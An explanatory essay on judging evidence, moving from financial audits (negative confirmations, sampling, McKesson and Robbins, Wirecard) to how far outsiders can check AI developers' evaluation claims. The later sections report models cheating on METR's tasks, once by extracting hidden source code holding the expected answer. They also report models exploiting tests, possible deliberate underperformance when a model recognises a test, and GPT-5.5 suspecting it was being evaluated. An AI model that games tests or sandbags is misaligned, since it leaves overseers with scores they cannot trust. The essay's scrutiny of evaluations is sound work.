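A negative confirmation asks customers to reply only if they disagree with the stated balance. Suppose 30% of customers who see a wrong balance write back. The probability of silence is 100% if the balance is right and 70% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. If the company invented the customer, nobody will reply and the ratio is 1. FRC (2023) banned negative confirmations in British audits, while the PCAOB allows them only in combination with other tests.

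Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor ask a third party for confirmation, often because of a legal dispute. The international rules, summarised in ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, then require the auditor to ask for evidence that the reason is genuine, reconsider the risk of fraud and look for other evidence.

### What 59 random items can show

Nobody can check every invoice of a large company, so auditors examine a sample. If chance alone decides which items go into it, and the list is much longer than the sample:

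chance of a clean sample = (1 − share of false items)^(number of items)

If 5% of the items on a list are false, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no false items is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no false items in such a sample therefore has strong evidence that fewer than 5% of the items on the list are false, but much weaker evidence that none are. If 1% were false, 55% of such samples would contain no false items, and she would need to sample 299 items to bring that chance below 5%.

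The calculation fails if the company chooses the items. Suppose it has 10,000 invoices, of which 500 are false. It can hand over 59 of the 9,500 genuine ones, so the sample will be clean whether or not any invoices are false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and asking for another 59 would not help.

Random selection can provide only weak evidence if the company learns which items were drawn in time to forge their paperwork. Suppose 5% of invoices are false, and the auditor draws 59 and announces their numbers a week before her visit. If the company can forge convincing paperwork for nine in ten of the false ones, only 0.5% of the items she draws will be both false and detectable. Her chance of finding no false invoices is then 0.995^59, or 74%. A clean sample therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 20 if she had not announced the selection.

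A company can also learn the auditor's habits. If the auditor always examines invoices above €10,000, the company can write false ones for €9,900. The PCAOB lets auditors select all large or suspicious items but does not let them project the results to the rest, because those items are not typical. It makes sense to examine the large items and take a random sample of the others.

A random sample of invoices can miss a fraud that sits in one entry. If a single false invoice among 10,000 accounts for a quarter of the money, a sample of 59 invoices has about a 0.6% chance of including it. Auditors can instead draw 59 euros at random from the total and examine the invoice each one belongs to, which reduces the chance of missing the false invoice to 0.75^59, or less than one in ten million. Even if the sample includes the false invoice, an auditor who compares it with a false delivery note from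 the same forger will record it as sound.

### McKesson and Robbins: stock that existed on paper

Forged papers of this kind deceived the auditors of McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company, until its treasurer grew suspicious and the fraud came out in December 1938. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers had faked a trade in crude drugs, supposedly with stock in Canadian warehouses and customers abroad. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 1940 that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. The fictitious assets were about $10 million in stock and $9 million that customers supposedly owed.

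The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had compared the books with orders, invoices and shipping papers. The records agreed because the same people had produced them all. The auditors did not inspect the warehouses or write to the customers, and the profession did not then require either. The Commission accepted that they had largely followed normal practice, but found they had shown too little vigilance and curiosity. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made it standard procedure to attend stock counts and write to debtors.

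A visit to the warehouses would very probably have exposed the fraud. An auditor who picked ten dollars at random from the company's reported assets and tried to trace each one to a real asset would have missed the false assets only about one time in twelve. Letters to the customers might have worked less well, because one of the brothers ran the office of W. W. Smith, the supposed sales agent for the trade, and could have answered any letter that arrived there.

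### Wirecard: letters from the wrong party

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed large profits from partners in Asia who processed card payments for it. It said the proceeds were in bank accounts that a trustee controlled. Its auditor, EY, gave it clean opinions. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), the company became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist.

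The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that in its audits for 2016 to 2018, EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. This is consistent with a statement Wirecard (2020) issued that May, which cites contracts, settlement records and balance confirmations from the partners and the trustees as proof of its revenue, but no confirmation from a bank.

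Wirecard was the trustee's client, so the trustee was not an independent source, even though it was a separate firm. The bank was the party that would know the balance, and a direct request to it would probably have exposed the missing money years earlier. The other documents added little evidence, since they came from Wirecard or its partners. EY was in much the same position as the German officer who counted several British-controlled agents as separate witnesses.

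Wirecard's board had meanwhile hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate press allegations of fraud. Ravlic reports in *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* that Wirecard did not cooperate and that its managers tried to delay the work. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the disputed revenue existed. Wirecard told investors that the report had identified no incriminating evidence of "balance sheet forgery", but this was little reassurance because the company had obstructed the investigation.

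For the 2019 accounts, Wirecard had a new trustee, and the paperwork showed the money in two banks in the Philippines. This time EY checked with the banks, and both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The banks found that junior employees had apparently signed some of the documents. Even a document from a real bank may therefore be worthless unless the auditor confirms it with someone who has the authority to answer.

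APAS (2023), the German audit regulator, found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018 and took action against the firm and five auditors. It fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years, according to Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023). APAS did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. Other firms have also had trouble with confirmations. In explaining its new confirmation rules in the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB cited continued inspection findings and enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

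### How sure an auditor has to be

An ordinary audit gives reasonable assurance. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, the auditor reaches it when she has enough good evidence to reduce audit risk to "an acceptably low level", which the standard does not quantify. Her opinion is a positive statement that the accounts give a fair picture.

A review, which companies often commission for half-year accounts, gives only limited assurance. The reviewer mostly asks questions and compares figures with expectations, and seldom writes to banks or counts stock. He concludes that nothing has come to his attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. The strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly he checked.

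Suppose 20% of companies have a material misstatement. If a full audit misses one in ten of these, 2.4% of companies with a clean opinion have false accounts. If a review misses half, the figure is 11%. A reader who treats a review as equivalent to a full audit will accept more than four times as many false accounts as she thinks.

The burden of proof falls on the company in both cases. If an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence about something important, she must qualify her opinion or decline to give one, even if she has found no error. EY could have done so in any of the years when it lacked a reply from the bank.

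### When the audited party pays

Companies nearly everywhere pay their own auditors, as Wirecard paid EY, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. AI developers that commission audits of their own models create the same conflict of interest. Auditors also have a reputation to lose, which Hume thought a good reason to trust a witness, but some clients may prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

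The effect is hard to measure in financial audits because nobody knows the correct figures. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured it for pollution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, and about half, chosen at random, stayed under this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

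Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories complied when only 41% did, an overclaim ratio of 2.3. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors inspected factories under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement. Factories under the new system also cut their emissions.

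The experiment changed the assignment, the pay and the checking together, so its results don't separate their effects. The repeat measurements alone would have made lying risky. If an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that the technicians would repeat none of them was only 11% (0.8^10). Without the central fund, though, the factory would still have been the customer, and an auditor who reported honestly for fear of being caught might have lost business to one willing to take the risk.

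The results apply best to financial claims that someone else can check again soon afterwards. A second auditor could ask the same bank about the same balance, which would have exposed EY's reliance on the trustee. A repeat check works less well for the value of an unfinished building or a disputed patent, because two honest auditors may reach different answers. In most listed companies, a board committee now chooses the auditor, which gives the finance director less influence over the auditor, but the company still pays the fee. Gujarat went further and adopted random assignment for its pollution auditors in 2015.

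## AI evaluation results that outsiders can rerun

In Gujarat, independent technicians could repeat an auditor's measurement at a factory. Outsiders can often check an AI developer's published scores in the same way. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Anyone who has the tasks and can use the model can run the test again. But they can't see the developer's own run, so when the two scores differ, they have to work out whether the developer exaggerated or the two sides ran different tests.

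### How a developer produces a score

GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. The developer sends the model each question with instructions for answering. A program finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, testers often repeat the whole test and average the results.

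Anyone rerunning a benchmark has to choose prompts and settings. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of developers, looked at four programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that no two used the same ones. When it varied them for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, although the test has so few questions that the differences could have been chance. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Epoch AI recorded 15% on the same test for a model called Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% or so expected from guessing, because the model often gave its answers in the wrong format.

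The choices matter more when the model has to complete a task in many steps, such as repairing a piece of software. Testers then run the model through a harness, which is the set of software, tools and settings it works with. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success on another programming test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, rose by six percentage points when engineers removed the limits on memory and processing power. Under tight limits, some models ran out of memory while installing standard tools, before writing any of the solution. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than three points unless the testers used matching setups.

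Developers sometimes run only part of a test. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

The number of attempts can change a score far more. If a model gets several tries and one success is enough:

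chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on every task will solve 67% of them if it gets five independent attempts at each. But if it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts won't help. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills whose reported score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

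Developers also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They might try ten prompts and keep the one that scores highest. If all ten are equally good and each score has a chance error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average, because the developer has picked the luckiest result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of governments, therefore recommends choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Publishing only the best of several complete runs inflates a score in the same way.

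### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

To check developers' scores, Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models, each from a different developer. It treated its own score for each model as the true average and counted the gap between the two scores as significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

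| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
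| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the eight gaps is significant. Epoch concludes that most developers' scores match its own closely and that systematic overestimation seems rare.

The test could only have caught large exaggerations. With a standard error of 2.7 points, roughly the average in the table, a gap has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, the test would have missed it about four times in five.

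Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points. This count excludes Mistral, which did not publish a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that developers' scores are systematically higher.

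If the developer and Epoch used the same 198 questions, the gap between their scores can be tested more precisely. Epoch's standard errors are about the size expected from drawing 198 questions at random from a much larger pool, which is the right uncertainty for predicting how a model would do on new questions. But if the 198 questions happen to suit a model, they raise both scores equally, so they can't explain a gap between them.

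Suppose a model always gets 150 of the questions right and 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 38. Its score on a single run then has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the average of 16 runs has one of 0.4. If the developer and Epoch each averaged 16 runs, a gap of 1.1 points between them would be statistically significant. A question-by-question comparison would show how much the scores actually vary between runs, but it requires the developer's results for each question as well as Epoch's. Epoch publishes the logs of its GPQA runs.

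Even a significant gap would not show that a developer inflated its score. Developers know which settings suit their models, while Epoch uses the same simple setup for every model. Errors in an outsider's run, such as requests that time out or replies that are cut short, nearly always lower the score. An honest developer could therefore easily report a score a point higher than Epoch's.

The evaluator's score can also be less independent of the developer's than it looks. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's score and investigate any large discrepancy, in case their copy of the model is faulty. This is sensible, but evaluators who look for faults only when the scores disagree will tend to get scores closer to the developer's.

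Eight models are also too few to show that overestimation is rare. Even if Epoch had chosen them at random and its test caught every exaggeration, finding none in eight would be consistent with a rate as high as 31%. At least one model outside the table had a large discrepancy. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch thinks it and Anthropic used different settings but can't tell which differences mattered, because testers often don't publish their settings. The comparison in the table is good evidence against large exaggerations for these eight models on this test, but little evidence about small ones.

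### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which no other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10%, according to Dataconomy (2025).

OpenAI's score for o3 was 2.5 times Epoch's, but both may be correct. BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying in December that the company got over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a great deal of computing power to work on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

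GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reproduces Epoch's three possible explanations for why OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch did: OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have tested o3 on an earlier version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later version with 290. If the 290 include the original 180, the change of version can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the 180 solved 45 problems, so even if it failed all 110 new ones, it would score 15.5% on the larger set, still above Epoch's score.

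The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, reported a fourth difference. It said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Epoch's rerun was therefore good evidence of what customers could expect, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI had reported its December result truthfully.

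OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% that OpenAI reported for a run in which the model could use Python with the 11% that Epoch got using its own harness.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta deliberately entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena from the one it released to the public. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two answers from unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models by these votes. In April 2025 Meta's entry ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to voters.

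Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard had a name ending in "Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but readers were not told that they couldn't get the model that had earned the score. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for anyone to examine. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers in these comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena then ranked the public version, which came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

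Choosing which score to publish can mislead readers even when the public model is the one tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Some developers could test many versions this way and disclose only the best result. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a chance error of 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, and picking the best one is ordinary product development. Readers can't tell how much of the lead is real unless they see the other 26 scores.

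Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had submitted its own models to the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they had also submitted private versions to measure the advantage this gave. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions each company can test at once.

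### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

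| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than anything else. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

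OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for this kind of harness two months earlier. It explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its products use the same two settings, so the higher score was also closer to what its customers would get.

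Someone comparing Astra with another company's model should use the Standard figure, because both models would have faced the same conditions. A customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools has better reason to use the Provider Adapter figure. Many people mistakenly mixed the two by comparing the 99.9% that OpenAI cited when it launched Astra with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had done the same in its own coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score was about eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison makes it nearly thirteen times.

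### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Two evaluators can also agree on everything a model did and still report different scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

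In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts such attempts.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
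| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The rule for scoring cheating matters a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops the tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rule puts the model's time horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above. METR has few longer tasks, so it can't tell from its data how far above.

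Like the American submarines' unconfirmed hits, the cheating attempts are inconclusive, since they don't show whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as failures makes sense for a customer who needs honest work, but may underestimate the model's ability. Dropping them removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

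Evaluators also can't apply a rule about cheating unless they notice the cheating. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's successes and rejected those it had obtained by exploiting the test. A rerun that only counted passes would have produced the higher estimate again.

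METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided, so the outside evaluation relied in part on self-reported results. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

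### When the developer benefits from a low score

In tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, a low score suggests that the model is safe to release. The developer then has little reason to keep looking for a better prompt or harness, so a hurried test can produce a reassuring result even if the developer is honest.

As with an auditor's review, a test that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to catch a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that tests never give false alarms. If a test that would detect the ability 30% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls only to 15%. If the test would detect it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%.

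The best direct comparison comes from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51 on the same part of the test. Anthropic's next version scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the improvement between the two models. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman also describes a set of hacking tests on which Meta's model scored 5% and outside researchers later raised the score to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but the 5% score was poor evidence for that conclusion.

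XBOW, a company that sells automated security tests, gives a firsthand account of getting more from GPT-5 than its developer, OpenAI, did (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). OpenAI had reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking exercises as the earlier o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW ran GPT-5 in its own harness, which has specialised tools and several agents working together. The pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose to 79%, from 55% with a combination of Anthropic's and Google's models. On real websites, the system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

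XBOW used different tasks from OpenAI's, so its test was not a rerun, and the company has an interest in showing that its product makes models much more capable. XBOW compared GPT-5 with other companies' models, while OpenAI compared it with o3, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But XBOW used the same harness before and after the change, so its result is good evidence that GPT-5 could contribute more to real hacking than OpenAI's tests had shown. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds and that a better harness could raise them substantially.

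More computing power can have the same effect. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, cited in OpenAI's playbook, performance on simulated network attacks improved by up to 59% when the computing budget rose tenfold, and was still improving at the largest budget tested. OpenAI now calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure.

One success by an outsider refutes a claim that a model cannot do something, but even many failures cannot prove the claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators who want to rule out misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A model might also do badly on purpose because it recognises a test, and every rerun could then give the same low score. Apollo, another testing organisation, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by making clear that a high score might block the model's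 release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested.

### What a rerun cannot settle

If a model has seen the questions and answers during training, a rerun will reproduce its inflated score. The best check is to test the model on questions the developer has never seen.

FrontierMath shows how hard an independent check can be to arrange. OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owns them, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had access to most of the solutions. That does not show that OpenAI trained its models on them. Epoch said it was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on these than on the other 250, leaked solutions would be a likely explanation.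 But with so few problems, a model that solves about 25% of the benchmark would have to score about 13 percentage points lower on the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Rerunning a test repeats its faults. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, whoever runs the test. A model that scores 98% has probably learned the key's wrong answers. To find such errors, someone has to check the questions and answers, not just rerun the test.

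An evaluator may not be testing the model that earned the published score. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the same as the public one. Even when anyone can download a model, the companies that run it for customers may run it badly. Epoch found that GPQA Diamond scores for the same downloadable model varied between these companies, some of which cut answers short. One company did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

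An evaluator can avoid relying on a developer's reported results by running a downloadable model on her own computers, although she may make mistakes of her own. With a closed model, she can use only the version the developer offers, and must trust the developer that it is the version it tested. She has even less evidence for measurements developers make inside the company, because nobody outside can repeat them.

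## AI developers' claims that outsiders cannot rerun

Some of the most important claims AI developers make are about models no customer can use and work done entirely inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this takes direct evidence from inside companies like Anthropic. That is probably true, but it leaves the evaluator depending on the company's account of itself. She can look for evidence of the claimed outcome outside the company, or for somebody with less at stake who has seen the records.

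### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure is for August and comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it leads, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

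Anthropic placed work on this scale by having its own models rate it from Slack messages and other internal records. Such records have an advantage over a survey because staff wrote the messages to get their work done, not to answer a question about Claude. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeated the criticism after allowing for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

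Work records have gaps too. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, and if two colleagues discuss that direction in person, the records will contain no message about it. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides the work into units. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person one hour, while the other 74 would each take five. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours.

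The rating model will also make mistakes. As a formula:

reported share = true share × share of led tasks it recognises + (1 − true share) × share of other tasks it mislabels

If the model correctly labels 90% of the tasks that Claude led and mislabels 10% of the others, a reported share of 26% means a true share of 20%. If it mislabels 20% of the others instead, the true share is below 9%.

The February figure limits how large a constant error could be. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, it can't have mislabelled much more than 1% of February's tasks as AL4, or it would have reported a higher share. The same error rate would hardly change the August figure. But the error rate may have grown. The model had few chances to mistake lower-level work for AL4 when most work was far below that level, and it has many more now that most work is at AL3, one level below. The rise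 is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figure of 26%.

A rater that the claimant built is not independent of the claimant. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude tends to describe half-finished work as complete, another Claude model may tend to rate it as complete.

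It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would prefer. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. It could also show that the company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already has, according to a comment reproduced by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.)

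### Traces that could bear on the 26%

Outsiders could check the figure most directly by drawing tasks at random from Anthropic's records and rating them without seeing the model's answers. If the true share were 26%, a sample of 200 tasks would usually give an estimate between 20% and 32%, which is precise enough to expose a large error. But outsiders reading the same messages would also miss anything the messages leave out. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) raises the possibility that other developers could reproduce the index and third parties could validate their results.

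Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents, AI models that carry out tasks with some independence, were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This is good evidence of heavy use but weak evidence that the agents led the work, since an agent can work all night on a task that a person has specified in every detail. Anthropic could use its computer logs to measure how often a person stepped in.

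Readers can at least check whether the published figures are consistent. Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Business Today puts this at one or two in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Agents made just over a billion decisions in August, or about 230 million a week, so each transcript would contain only two to five decisions, which seems very few for research work. The transcript and decision figures probably cover different groups of agents or count different things, and combining them is unreliable without knowing which.

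Another sign is how fast Anthropic's models improve, because a company whose AI does much of the research should make faster progress. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected to find so much.

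This fits the 26% figure but doesn't confirm it. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, the 64% of work at AL3 would also have to go 1.6 times as fast. That is plausible, but so are many other combinations, and extra computing power could explain some of the acceleration.

Outsiders can see only part of this trace. According to thezvi, the case for a steady acceleration depends on results from unreleased models, and someone who looked only at public ones could argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted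 most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer, but they still can't check the reasoning.

### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Outsiders can check some results from an unreleased model without using it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. TNW reported that in October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs.

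A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, written precisely enough for a program to check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. An author can type "sorry" in place of a step to be filled in later, so a reader can search the file for that word to find such gaps. The word does not appear in OpenAI's August files.

Anyone can download the files and run the checker, so the author's honesty and motives don't matter here. If a theorem did not follow from the axioms, the checker would almost certainly reject the proof, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is very large. Without such files, a reader needs specialists to check the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers the company's attempts at ten other research problems, acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

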